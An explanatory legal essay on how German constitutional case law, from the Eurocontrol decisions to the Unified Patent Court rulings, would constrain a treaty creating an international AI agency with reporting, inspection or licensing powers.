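# European constitutional courts' limits on transferring sovereign powers to international bodies, and what they mean for an international AI agency

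## What the courts review and what an AI agency might be empowered to do

A constitutional court specializes in deciding whether statutes and other acts of the state comply with the constitution. Germany, Italy, Poland and Hungary each have one, and France's Constitutional Council does comparable work. All five have had to decide how far a parliament may go in letting an international body exercise public authority inside the country. Most of their cases concern the European Union, but the limits they have set are also relevant to other international bodies. Researchers and governments have begun to propose such a body for artificial intelligence. The German Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe has developed the most complete set of limits, mostly through cases decided by its Second Senate.

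Germany's constitutional court can stop the country from joining a treaty that the government has already signed. Before Germany can become a party to any major treaty, parliament must pass a statute, the act of approval, which allows the Federal President to ratify the treaty and gives it effect in German law. Like any other statute, the act ranks below the constitution, so the court can declare it void, in which case the President may not ratify. The court does not annul the treaty itself, and the other signatories can go ahead without Germany unless the text makes German ratification a condition.

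Once Germany has ratified a treaty, it is bound to the other parties, and under the law of treaties it cannot excuse a breach by pointing to its own constitution. Unlike the French constitution, the German one has no special procedure for reviewing a treaty before ratification. Plaintiffs therefore challenge the act of approval after parliament has voted but before ratification, and Federal Presidents have repeatedly withheld their signature until the court had ruled.

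The court can also step in years later, when someone in Germany contests a decision by the body that the treaty created. The judges then ask whether the body protects basic rights well enough, whether it has stayed within its powers (ultra vires review), and whether its decision leaves the core of the constitution intact (identity review). So the court could review the text of a treaty for an AI agency first, and then the agency's decisions for as long as it operated.

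### Five provisions of the Basic Law

Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's 1949 constitution, sets out the ordinary route for treaties. Treaties that regulate Germany's political relations or touch matters on which the federal parliament legislates need parliament's consent in the form of a federal statute. Under such a treaty, Germany has obligations to other states, and German authorities carry them out under German law. For example, if Germany promised to collect reports from AI companies and pass them to a secretariat abroad, the companies would deal only with a German office acting under a German statute.

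Article 24(1) goes further: "The Federation may by a law transfer sovereign powers to international organizations." Sovereign powers are a state's powers to make, apply and enforce binding law within its territory. Erich Vranes's *German Constitutional Foundations of, and Limitations to, EU Integration* gives the common German reading as the competence to regulate legal relationships through legislation, administration and adjudication. The word "transfer" is a little misleading, since Germany does not literally hand over a power, and the court itself has called the wording imprecise. Germany gives up its claim to be the only source of authority in its legal order, so that an outside body's decisions can take legal effect there without a further national act. If an agency in Geneva could forbid a company in Munich to start a computation, and the prohibition was legally binding without any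 further German act, Germany would have transferred a sovereign power.

Until 1992 Article 24 was also the legal basis for Germany's membership of the European Communities. Most lawyers thought it too weak a basis for the Maastricht Treaty, which founded the European Union, and parliament added Article 23 specifically for the Union. Article 23 commits Germany to European integration but sets conditions. The Union must respect democratic, social and federal principles, the rule of law and subsidiarity (the principle that a higher level of government acts only where a lower one cannot do the job adequately), and it must protect basic rights to a standard essentially comparable to Germany's. Every transfer under Article 23 needs the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, and some need a two-thirds majority in both chambers, whereas Article 24 requires only "a law".

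A worldwide AI agency would normally fall under Article 24, but the boundary is not quite firm. Vranes points out that the court has applied the limits on European integration to separate international treaties closely intertwined with it, such as the one that set up the euro area's rescue fund. The same limits might apply to an AI treaty that relied heavily on EU legislation or institutions.

Article 79(3) puts part of the constitution beyond amendment, however large the majority. It protects the division of the country into federal states, their participation in principle in legislation, and the principles of Articles 1 and 20, meaning human dignity, democracy, the social and federal state and the rule of law. German lawyers call this protected core "constitutional identity". Article 23 refers to Article 79(3) expressly. For Article 24, the court inferred a similar limit from the rest of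 the constitution as early as the 1970s.

Article 38, the last of the five, guarantees that citizens elect the Bundestag, the main chamber of parliament, in general, direct, free, equal and secret elections. In its judgments on the Maastricht Treaty (1993) and the Lisbon Treaty (2009), the court held that this includes a right to elect a parliament that still has something to decide. If the Bundestag gives away too much power, the vote loses its substance and every voter's right is violated. This is a generous reading, since it lets any voter bring a complaint about how the state is organised. Without it, most of the German cases on treaties would never have come to court.

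### How a case reaches Karlsruhe

Most challenges to treaties have begun with a constitutional complaint. Anyone who claims that public authority has violated their basic rights, or certain equivalent rights such as the right to vote under Article 38, may lodge one. Normally a complainant has to show a personal, present and direct injury, which is hard to do with a treaty that is not yet in force. Complainants can meet this requirement by relying on Article 38, because the act of approval itself would cause the loss of parliamentary power. But a complainant who does so and thinks an AI agency unwise or too expensive has to recast that objection as a claim about what the Bundestag could no longer decide.

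A case can also reach the court as a dispute between state organs, in which one constitutional organ, or a part of one, claims that another has infringed its rights. Parliamentary groups may bring such a case, including on behalf of the Bundestag as a whole, even when its majority has no complaint. This lets the opposition go to court without relying on anyone's basic rights. The Green group used this procedure over the euro rescue fund, complaining that the government had given parliament too little information and given it too late. In June 2012 the court agreed. According to Vranes, it held that treaties closely related to EU law count as EU matters, and that the government therefore had to inform the Bundestag comprehensively and early enough for it to have a say. The case concerned the government's conduct during negotiations, well before there was a ratified treaty to challenge.

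A case's file number shows which route it took. "2 BvR" marks a constitutional complaint before the Second Senate, and "2 BvE" marks a dispute between organs. Cases can also arrive by other routes, such as a reference from a lower court. A reference requires a pending lawsuit in which the contested rule matters, so it usually comes too late for a new treaty.

### Proposed agencies and their powers

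The published designs for an international AI agency differ most over whom the agency would deal with. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave companies to national regulators. It would set minimum standards for overseeing frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), monitor whether each state meets them, and certify those that do. It could monitor firms directly only as a service to states that wanted this.

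This scheme would put pressure on countries through trade. Participating states would use their own laws to ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries, and they could stop selling specialised chips to those countries. After some lead time, certification might itself require such laws, so a government that wanted to be lenient with a violator would risk losing its own certificate. Losing the certificate could hurt a country badly, but the harm would come through other countries' customs rules, and no decision of the organisation would take legal effect inside a member state.

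Trager and colleagues chose this structure mainly to protect industrial secrets, not for constitutional reasons. States with leading laboratories fear that foreign inspectors would steal those secrets, and using a national regulator eases that fear. But everyone else then has to trust that regulator.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start from the assumption that such trust does not exist. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation, and they want to halt progress towards AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task until developers can build it safely. Their draft sorts training runs, the long computations in which developers build a model from data, by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) each one uses:

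- above 10^24 operations, the agreement prohibits the run;
- between 10^22 and 10^24, "coalition authorities" must approve and monitor it;
- below 10^22, the developer needs no permission.

The agreement's upper threshold is low enough that it would forbid training runs as large as DeepSeek-R1's. That Chinese model, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, by the figures that Scher and colleagues cite.

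The inspection powers are just as far-reaching. Any cluster of chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips and would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. The agreement would also restrict some research on algorithms, and would use whistleblower programmes and interviews with researchers to detect violations. If states or groups defied it, the coalition could start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and escalate to disrupting their work.

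A constitutional lawyer would be more interested in who gives approval and who governs under this draft than in its numbers. "Coalition authorities" could mean a German ministry or an international office, and a German court would care a good deal about which of them signs the approval. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its initial members, would run the agreement. The thresholds could change after the agreement took effect, and the draft requires only a few parties to consent to a change so that the regime can react quickly. Germany might therefore become subject to a stricter threshold on which it had never voted.

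*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, also from 2023, lies somewhere between the two. It describes an organisation that sets standards, helps states adopt them and may monitor compliance. It also raises the question of more intrusive work, detecting and inspecting large data centres, modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards.

The newest outline comes from governments and is much less detailed. In September 2026, the leaders of some twenty countries and the President of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. German Chancellor Friedrich Merz signed, but the list published on 21 September,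 which remained open, included no French, Italian, Polish or Hungarian leader. "Enable verification" could mean anything from a shared testing manual to a right of entry, and the call does not mention licensing.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

Nobody is yet negotiating a treaty that would give an agency such powers. The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 commits its signatories to common methods for evaluating frontier models, sharing information about serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Developers also promise mechanisms for shutting their models down. The call's text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China and Germany are not on the list.

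The Paris Call is cautious about oversight. Companies are to comply with safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities", which also supervise them. At the international level, the signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the document lacks teeth. That weakness is also why it raises no problem for a constitutional court, since it creates no body or legal duty that a parliament would have to approve or a plaintiff could challenge.

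Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, went further. At the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

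A Secretary-General can ask for such things but cannot impose them, and allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that the current one leaves office at the end of December. Even if states did produce a framework by late 2027, it could be another declaration. The framework would bind Germany and give an agency powers there only if states wrote it as a treaty and the German parliament passed an act of approval. But "independent oversight" could come to include inspections, so the time to consider constitutional limits is while the text can still be changed.

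### An example agency in three versions

No international AI agency exists, so this section tests a hypothetical one against those limits. It is based on a treaty open to all states, and Germany is a party. The agency has three versions, each keeping the powers of the previous one.

- Version A receives reports. Governments and companies tell it about large training runs and serious incidents, and it publishes its findings. No one has a legal duty to act on a finding. This is roughly the reporting side of the Paris Call, with a permanent secretariat and a treaty behind it.
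- Version B also sends inspectors into data centres and laboratories, where they examine chips and records and question staff. They report what they find, but they cannot order a company to do or stop anything. The physical access in the draft by Scher and colleagues is the model.
- Version C also licenses training runs above a computing threshold. A company must apply to the agency before it starts, and the agency's answer binds the company directly, with no German authority in between. It resembles the middle band of the same draft, once an international office and not a national one gives the approval.

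The certification body that Trager and colleagues propose does not exactly fit any of the three versions. It judges states, which version A does not, but it has no right to enter a building against a state's wishes.

All three versions would need an act of approval in Germany, because even a duty to report concerns matters on which the Bundestag legislates. A voter or a parliamentary group could therefore try to challenge any of them before the court, though a voter who challenged version A would struggle to identify any power the Bundestag had lost.

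## Deciding whether a treaty transfers sovereign powers: Article 24 and the Eurocontrol decisions

Anyone drafting a treaty for an AI agency has to decide early whether the treaty would transfer sovereign powers or only bind Germany as a state. Only a transfer lets the agency's decisions take effect in Germany without a further German act. *Defending sovereign statehood against transforming the union into a state* describes how this works for European law: by approving the treaty, parliament orders German authorities and courts to apply the outside body's law, and whatever that body later enacts within its powers takes effect without a new ratification.

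An AI treaty would need a federal statute whether or not it transfers sovereign powers. If it does, the statute has to cover those powers with some precision, and the transfer must leave the basic structure of the constitution intact. The classification also affects where a company can sue.

### Two companies and their air-traffic bills

The Federal Constitutional Court set out its test most fully in *Eurocontrol I* (1981), in which two air-tourism companies objected to charges from Eurocontrol, an organisation in Brussels. Germany and five other countries had founded Eurocontrol in 1960 to run air traffic control jointly in the upper airspace, above 7,500 metres. Each state remained responsible for the airspace below, but from December 1971 Eurocontrol collected a single charge for both levels. It billed one company $116,265.12 and the other $154,291.37, each for about a year of flights.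 These sums appear in the German text of the decision, which Stein (1982) introduces in *Der Beschluß des Bundesverfassungsgerichts vom 23. Juni 1981 zu Fragen des Rechtsschutzes*.

The companies sued in Munich and Düsseldorf, and the main issue soon became which country's courts could hear the cases. Eurocontrol's terms made the charges payable in Brussels and gave jurisdiction to the Belgian courts. German judges disagreed about whether those terms were decisive. The Munich court thought it could at least examine the charges for German lower airspace. The higher administrative court for North Rhine-Westphalia at first held that German courts had jurisdiction over Eurocontrol, but that its bills were not official orders that a court could annul, because Eurocontrol had no power to enforce them in Germany. In 1977 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the Belgian courts had jurisdiction,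 reasoning that a single charge for all member states would not stay uniform if each state's courts reviewed it separately.

The companies complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, relying on Article 19(4) of the Basic Law, which guarantees access to a court to anyone whose rights public authority has violated. The court replied that the guarantee covers only German public authority, and that Eurocontrol exercised an authority of its own. In the court's view, Germany's role in creating Eurocontrol made no difference. Hardly any international body can operate in Germany without German involvement or at least toleration, so if involvement were enough, almost every such body would count as German.

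### What counts as a transfer

The judges also had to explain why imposing charges was an exercise of sovereign power. They pointed out that the charges were binding and exclusive, and that Eurocontrol set them unilaterally on the basis of legal provisions. The way Eurocontrol asserted its claims did not matter, so the power was sovereign even though Eurocontrol had to go to court to collect unpaid charges, like any private creditor.

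The court defined a transfer as it had in its 1974 decision on European Community law. Germany withdraws its exclusive claim to govern in some field and allows law from another source to apply there directly. The outside body then acts on its own authority, so the companies could not treat a Eurocontrol bill as a German act.

This definition is fairly easy to apply to an AI agency at the extremes. If the agency can issue a binding refusal to let a company train a model, Germany has transferred a sovereign power to it, even if the agency has no police and must sue to collect a fine. Germany has transferred nothing if the agency can only publish its opinion that the training run is unsafe, because the company may legally ignore that opinion.

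The court gave the legislature wide discretion over whether to transfer powers, how far to go and how to organise the body that receives them, including what legal remedies to provide. German courts did not have to take jurisdiction as a fallback if the remedies abroad were inadequate.

Article 24 did not, however, give parliament discretion to encroach on the basic structure of the constitution, which the court said included effective legal protection and the fundamental principles behind the basic rights. Legal protection did not have to match the German system in every respect. The court observed that other states would rarely agree to such a match, so insisting on it would often prevent Germany from concluding these treaties.

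The Belgian courts met this standard. The Brussels commercial court had already examined disputes over the charges thoroughly. It would not decide whether a German statute was unconstitutional, but the companies could still have a German court clarify that. The Federal Constitutional Court dismissed the complaints. It later developed the standard in cases on European law and the European Patent Office.

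### Approval "by a law"

The companies' better argument concerned the lower airspace. The 1960 treaty and its act of approval gave Eurocontrol the power to charge only for the upper airspace. The power to collect charges for the lower airspace came from two 1970 agreements, which the Bundestag never approved in a separate act. The transport minister put the arrangement into effect by order.

In principle, the court strictly applied Article 24(1)'s requirement that a transfer be made "by a law", which a minister's order based on a law does not meet. The court reasoned that a transfer changes the distribution of powers laid down in the constitution, and so amends the constitution in substance even though the text stays the same. Unlike Article 59(2), Article 24(1) makes no exception for minor matters.

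The court still let the arrangement stand. It reasoned that international organisations grow through many small steps, and that parliament need not pass a new act for each one if the founding treaty sets out their course precisely enough. The court called this course the integration agenda. The more technical an added power is, and the more it merely helps the organisation do an existing job, the less it needs its own act. Collecting one combined charge was an addition of this kind. A 1970 amendment to the Air Traffic Act had also expressly allowed Eurocontrol to collect the money. The court left open whether control of the lower airspace itself would have needed a separate act.

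An AI agency's founders could probably rely on this reasoning if they later moved the filing of reports to a new electronic system. They would find it much harder to justify turning an inspectorate into a licensing body this way, because licensing would be a new kind of power.

Eurocontrol also shows that states can take back powers they have transferred. Stein notes that in February 1981, four months before the decision, the member states signed a protocol under which Eurocontrol would lose its executive powers over air traffic but continue to collect charges.

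### The programmer in Karlsruhe

The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on Eurocontrol again in *Eurocontrol II*, decided on 10 November 1981. The complainant, a programmer in the organisation's Karlsruhe office, wanted German courts to order his continued employment as his five-year appointment was running out. They sent him to the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization in Geneva, which heard Eurocontrol's staff disputes. The Constitutional Court found this acceptable because the tribunal was a genuine court with independent judges and a proper procedure.

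The court left open whether an organisation's power over its own staff involves a transfer of sovereign powers at all, but it had "serious doubts". A transfer requires Germany to withdraw an exclusive claim to govern something, and it is not obvious that Germany ever had such a claim over the internal staff rules of an international organisation. So an AI agency could probably appoint, discipline and dismiss its inspectors, including those who work in Germany, without using Article 24(1).

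### The missiles of 1983

Both Eurocontrol cases concerned decisions addressed to a particular person or company. Three years later, the court had to consider whether Germany also transfers sovereign powers when it lets someone else decide what happens on German soil, even if no one in Germany is given an order.

In November 1983 the federal government consented to the stationing of American Pershing-2 and cruise missiles with nuclear warheads, under a NATO decision of 1979. The Greens in the Bundestag brought a dispute between state organs, arguing that the government had needed a statute. In its Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984)

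 version, the judgment treats the stationing of the missiles and the decision to fire them separately. Letting an ally keep weapons in Germany was not in itself a transfer, because Germany gave up no exclusive right by allowing it. But the right to decide on their use came with the stationing, and that decision lay with the American President. Germany could no longer determine alone whether anyone used these weapons from its territory. The court held that this was tantamount to a transfer.

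The government had argued that there was no transfer. The court disagreed and loosened the test. It held that a transfer can be revocable, can concern a power that may never be used, and need not give the organisation a power to take measures "with direct legal consequences for individuals". The court found a transfer because Germany's consent formed an essential legal basis for the outside decision. Germany had a right to consultation but no veto, and the court accepted this, at least in so sensitive a field.

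Article 24(1), however, covers transfers to international organisations, not to states such as the United States. The court avoided this problem by treating the President as a special organ of NATO when he decided on the missiles. An AI treaty could face the same problem. If the "coalition authorities" in the draft by Scher and colleagues turned out to be American or Chinese officials, Germany could use Article 24(1) only if those officials acted for the organisation and within its rules. Giving the power directly to the organisation would be safer.

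The court agreed with the Greens that sovereign powers had been transferred, but rejected their case by seven votes to one. It held that the Bundestag had already passed the necessary statute in 1955, in the acts approving NATO membership and the presence of foreign forces. It reasoned that a defence treaty has to be fairly open because strategy and weapons change quickly, and that the new missiles did not fundamentally change what parliament had approved. Justice Mahrenholz dissented because he did not believe that the parliament of 1955 could have authorised weapons that nobody could then imagine. He also objected to relaxing a formal safeguard for parliament on the grounds that it was impractical internationally. For AI, his objection seems stronger than the majority's reasoning, because a treaty could easily outlast several generations of the technology it regulates.

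### The court's partial retreat in 1994

German lawyers had previously used a narrower test. They spoke of a transfer only where an outside body could make rules or give orders that took effect even against the will of the responsible German authorities (Nolte 1994, *Bundeswehreinsätze in kollektiven Sicherheitssystemen*). The missile judgment made this test less clear, so that almost any binding cooperation between states could begin to look like a transfer, and some scholars criticised it sharply.

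On 12 July 1994 the court ruled on German participation in military operations over Bosnia, in the Adriatic and in Somalia. It now held that the command structures of NATO and the Western European Union, a European defence alliance, involved no transfer. It explained the missile judgment as a case about the effects of foreign power on German territory. Nolte found this explanation unconvincing, since a foreign commander's authority over German soldiers is hardly less serious. But he saw that it gave the court a clear boundary between the "transfer" of sovereign powers in Article 24(1) and their "limitation" in Article 24(2). He doubted that the boundary would last if states gave up the right to recall their troops.

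So a transfer normally requires that an outside decision take direct effect in Germany, and the missile judgment remains an exception for territory. That exception could matter a good deal for AI because it might cover data centres in Germany. If a treaty let an agency remotely switch off chips in a Frankfurt data centre, the agency would give no order to anyone, but Germany would no longer decide alone what happened there. A plaintiff could plausibly compare this with the missile case.

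### Collective security as another route

Article 24(2) of the Basic Law lets Germany join "a system of mutual collective security" to maintain peace. In doing so, Germany consents to limitations on its sovereign powers that secure a lasting peace. Some proposals for AI treaties borrow heavily from arms control, so Article 24(2) looks like an attractive legal basis for joining one.

It also leaves useful room to adapt in a field that moves as fast as AI. Joining such a system needs the legislature's approval under Article 59(2), but the Federal Constitutional Court (2001) held that its further development needs no specific approval as long as the treaty itself does not change. The government must stay within what parliament originally authorised.

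The court has read the term "system" broadly. According to Nolte's account of the 1994 judgment, states need only agree on rules for securing peace and build an organisation. They need not include the potential enemy, so a defensive alliance qualifies. The Bundestag's research service lists the United Nations, NATO and the European Union as examples. A treaty meant to stop a dangerous race between AI powers would have rules and an organisation, and its supporters could reasonably argue that it served peace.

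But Nolte also says that such a system cannot function unless at least its most important members are willing to contribute military forces. An agency that collects reports, inspects computers and issues licences does not need military forces, and its members do not promise to help one another against an attack. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose is closer to such a system, because its coalition could escalate to disrupting the work of states that defied it. If that meant armed operations with German soldiers, the Federal Constitutional Court's 1994 ruling would require the Bundestag's consent, generally in advance.

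Attaching the agency to the United Nations would not by itself solve the problem. An international organisation may act only within the tasks its founding treaty gives it. Nolte's example is the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, whose members could not simply agree to have it monitor air traffic.

Even if an AI body qualified under Article 24(2), it would probably still need Article 24(1) for its licences. The court has applied Article 24(2) to limits on the state and to command over its armed forces. A binding refusal to license a private company is much closer to a Eurocontrol charge. A treaty could rely on both provisions, using Article 24(2) for joint action against a state that breaks the rules and Article 24(1) for licensing companies.

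### Escorted inspectors and bound officials

Negotiators who want to avoid a transfer will probably want to put a German official between the agency and the company. Whether this works depends on what the official can decide.

If a German official orders a company to open its data centre under a German statute and brings the agency's inspectors along as experts, Germany is carrying out an ordinary treaty obligation. The company is dealing with German authority and can challenge the order in a German court. The official can also turn the inspectors away, even if Germany would break the treaty by doing so. But if the agency's own notice obliges the company to open its doors, Germany has transferred the power to order inspections, even if a German official accompanies the inspectors.

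A treaty might also give inspectors a standing right of entry and require a German escort who cannot object. The missile judgment suggests that admitting foreigners to German territory is not enough for a transfer. But a court would probably find a transfer here, because the inspectors could enter against the will of the German authorities, which is the criterion in the older test.

The case of a German licensing office that must follow the agency's finding is harder to decide. The office signs the refusal, so the company receives only a German decision, and on the narrow test there is no transfer. But if the act of approval makes the finding binding on the office, the finding has legal effect in Germany before anyone signs. None of the decisions from 1981 to 1994 settles the point. Much would depend on whether German law lets the office reject a finding. If it does, and Germany is then responsible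 to the other states for breaching the treaty, the arrangement looks like an ordinary treaty.

When it is unclear whether a treaty transfers sovereign powers, the Bundestag would do well to approve it expressly as a transfer and name the powers concerned. It has to pass a statute anyway, and Article 24(1) requires no special majority, although a treaty closely tied to the European Union could fall under the stricter rules of Article 23. Overlooking a transfer would be a worse mistake than approving one unnecessarily, because a transfer without the necessary statute does not satisfy Article 24(1).

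On this test, Germany would transfer no sovereign powers to version A of the example agency as long as German law, not the agency, obliges companies to report. It would transfer powers to version B only if the agency's inspectors could enter on the agency's authority alone. It would clearly transfer powers to version C, because the agency's refusal of a licence would bind a company in Germany without any German decision.

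## Finding the required majority: the Unified Patent Court rulings

The majority needed to transfer sovereign powers depends on which article of the Basic Law applies. An ordinary majority is enough under Article 24, but Article 23 requires two thirds of the members of the Bundestag and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat for a transfer that changes the constitution in substance. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the statute approving the Unified Patent Court Agreement because, although the Bundestag had passed it unanimously, far fewer than two thirds of its members were present.

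### A unanimous vote in a nearly empty chamber

Twenty-five EU member states signed the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court in February 2013. It created a single court for patent disputes that national courts had decided separately, with exclusive jurisdiction over most of them, including those about infringement and validity. The agreement could not enter into force until Germany, France and the United Kingdom had ratified it, so a delay in any one of them would delay it for every signatory.

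The Bundestag passed the act of approval on 10 March 2017 with no votes against. About 35 members were present, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Act of Approval to the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court* (2020). Thin attendance is common for uncontroversial business. The vote would have been enough for an ordinary statute, because the Bundestag checks for a quorum only if someone asks, and nobody did. But Article 79(2), the rule for constitutional amendments, requires two thirds of all members, not just those present. The Bundestag then had about 630 members, so the act needed about 420 votes and got roughly a twelfth of that.

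Ingve Björn Stjerna, a lawyer in Düsseldorf, lodged a constitutional complaint about the missing majority on 31 March 2017. He also objected to the status of the new court's judges and argued that the agreement broke EU law. The Federal Constitutional Court found these other objections inadmissible and considered only the majority. On 13 February 2020 it declared the act of approval void, by five votes to three.

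### How a complaint delays the President's signature

Stjerna had also asked for an injunction to stop ratification, but the court never had to decide on it. On 3 April 2017, three days after the complaint, the Federal President told the court that he would not sign the act, and that Germany would not ratify the agreement, until the court had ruled.

This is an established practice of German Presidents, although they cannot refuse a statute on political grounds. It keeps Germany from becoming bound by a treaty that the court may later find unconstitutional. For the same reason, the court accepts complaints as soon as the Bundestag and Bundesrat have finished with the act, though not before.

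The practice helps complainants a good deal. The court applies a very strict test before it suspends a statute, and an even stricter one if foreign policy is involved. When the President waits voluntarily, complainants get the same pause without passing that test.

### A voter's right to the correct procedure

Stjerna relied on Article 38, the right to vote. The court had already held that this right protects voters against a parliament that gives away too much power. The majority added that voters can insist on the Article 23 procedure for any transfer that article covers, even if the powers are modest. The court calls this a review of the formal lawfulness of a transfer.

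The majority's main reason, set out in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 13 February 2020* (2020), is that transfers are hard to undo. A later parliament with enough votes can reverse a constitutional amendment, but it cannot easily take a power back from an international body on its own. If parliament follows the wrong procedure, the transfer has no legal effect in Germany, and everything the new body did under it would be ultra vires (beyond its legal authority).

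In a 2014 judgment on the euro rescue fund, the same Senate had held that the two-thirds requirement generally gives individual voters no enforceable right. The majority distinguished that precedent on the grounds that the earlier case had not involved an irreversible transfer and that the court had expressly left room for complaints about ultra vires acts.

### Bodies outside the EU that still fall under Article 23

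The Unified Patent Court is not an EU institution, so the judges had to explain why Article 23 applied. They relied partly on its wording, which permits transfers for the purpose of European integration without naming the recipient and extends the two-thirds rule to "comparable regulations". The court also feared that if Article 23 covered only the EU itself, governments could set up "satellite bodies" to do an EU institution's work and avoid the stricter vote.

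The court therefore extended Article 23 to any treaty that supplements the EU's integration agenda or is otherwise closely tied to it. It listed several signs of such a tie:

- EU treaties provide a basis for the body, or EU legislation envisages it.
- EU institutions are a driving force behind the project or will help to carry it out.
- Only the EU and its member states are parties.
- The body's purpose is bound up with a policy area in which the EU has powers.
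- The states chose a separate treaty because they could not find the majorities for EU legislation.

No single sign is decisive, and the court weighs them together, though it singled out failed EU legislation as especially telling.

The patent agreement showed all of them. The EU treaties already allowed the Council, where national ministers meet, to give patent disputes to the EU's own court, but this required a unanimous decision and the approval of every member state, and it had never been done. Two EU regulations on a new European patent could not apply until the agreement entered into force. The European Commission had pressed for a central patent court since about 2000 and would have a role in that court's procedural rules. Only EU member states could join the agreement. Spain, Poland and Croatia had not signed, but the constitutional court saw no reason to treat the agreement differently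 because of that.

### Why a new court amends the constitution

Even under Article 23, some transfers need only a statute with the Bundesrat's consent. The two-thirds rule applies when a transfer amends or supplements the Basic Law "in substantive terms", or makes such changes possible, even if the text stays the same.

The Federal Constitutional Court readily found that the patent court agreement would amend the constitution in substance. Article 92 of the Basic Law gives judicial power to German courts, and the agreement would take a whole class of disputes away from them. The new court could order the seizure of assets or the inspection of premises in Germany, and appeals would stay within its own system. The judges held that any transfer of judicial powers that excludes German courts has this effect, however the new court is organised.

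The judges then went further than the case required. They said that giving new powers to the EU, or to a body closely tied to it, will generally need a two-thirds majority, especially where a treaty cuts into the legislative, administrative or judicial powers of the federation or the states. They reasoned that such bodies are not bound by the basic rights in the German constitution, and that it is hard to foresee how the integration agenda will develop. The exception is a power that parliament has already sufficiently anticipated in an earlier authorisation passed by a two-thirds majority.

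In its 1981 Eurocontrol ruling, the court said that transfers under Article 24 also amend the constitution in substance, yet Article 24 still requires only an ordinary statute. A world agency with sweeping powers could therefore need fewer votes than a small European office. The rules differ because European integration had already gone a long way when parliament wrote Article 23 in 1992, and parliament wanted stricter conditions for taking it further.

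### The three dissenters

Justices König, Maidowski and Langenfeld thought the court should have dismissed the complaint as inadmissible. In their view, the right to vote protects the Bundestag from losing its power to decide, and here the Bundestag had kept that power and used it, though without the required majority. They objected that the new right would let any voter ask for a general check on the lawfulness of a parliamentary decision.

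They also pointed out that parliament can easily repair a vote that fell short of the required majority by voting again, whereas no majority can approve a transfer that violates constitutional identity. A company facing enforcement of a patent judgment could also challenge the act of approval later, in an ordinary German court. They feared that the Bundestag would now seek a two-thirds majority for almost every treaty with a European connection as a precaution, although a democracy must also be able to decide by narrow majorities.

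The majority seems right to worry about what happens in the meantime. If a court decides cases for several years before anyone establishes that it had no authority in Germany, a new vote does not fully settle the status of those judgments. But the dissenters were right that when it is doubtful whether Article 23 applies, a government that can get a two-thirds majority has every reason to do so, and one that cannot may drop the treaty.

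### The second vote and the order of 2021

On the day the court published its ruling, Wolters Kluwer's *Federal Constitutional Court voids the German UPCA Ratification Law* (2020) noted that the Bundestag could in theory vote again. It called this "extremely unlikely", because the United Kingdom was leaving the project and the states would have to amend the agreement first. The Bundestag did vote again eight months later, on 26 November 2020. Wolters Kluwer's *German Bundestag approves legislation to ratify the Unified Patent Court Agreement* (2020) put the result at 571 to 73, while Mondaq's *Germany moves closer to ratification of UPC agreement* (2020) gave 570 to 72. Both counts were well above the 473 votes needed in the Bundestag, which was larger then. The Bundesrat approved the act on 18 December.

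Stjerna complained again, joined by another voter, an association for open standards in software and a company specialising in AI programming. In January 2021 the President again agreed to wait. This time the Federal Constitutional Court ruled within about six months of the Bundesrat's vote. Its *Order of 23 June 2021* refused an injunction because the complaints themselves were inadmissible.

With the majority no longer in dispute, the complainants mostly attacked the design of the patent court. Its judges serve renewable six-year terms and, the complainants said, have no adequate remedy against dismissal. The Federal Constitutional Court replied that these are objections about the rule of law, whereas the right to vote protects only the core of democracy. A voter who wants to rely on it has to show, for instance, one of three things:

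- The treaty lets the new body decide for itself what powers it has.
- The treaty gives the body a blanket authorisation without the necessary safeguards.
- The treaty considerably reduces the Bundestag's own powers, especially over the budget.

Any one of these is enough, and the list is not exhaustive. The court also mentioned cases where voters would be subject to a political authority they cannot escape or influence on equal terms, and cases where a body's organisation lacks the minimum democratic legitimation and oversight.

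The AI company failed for a different reason. It relied on its own right to effective legal protection, arguing that it might one day have to defend a patent case before the new court. The judges found this too uncertain, even though the company had already filed an opposition to someone else's patent. A developer who expects to need an AI agency's licence some day would probably fail for the same reason, but one whose planned training run the treaty would directly prohibit would have a better case.

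The President signed the act in August 2021, and the Unified Patent Court opened on 1 June 2023, six years and two months after Stjerna's first complaint. The German proceedings account for only part of that time, because they had ended by the summer of 2021, apart from formalities, and the participating states then had to recruit judges and set up the court. In November 2020, *Will the UPC launch in 2022* (Schulze, 2020) still discussed an opening in 2022. But the complaints of 2020 delayed the signature by about half a year, although all of them were inadmissible, and such a delay could harm a treaty meant to respond quickly to advances in AI.

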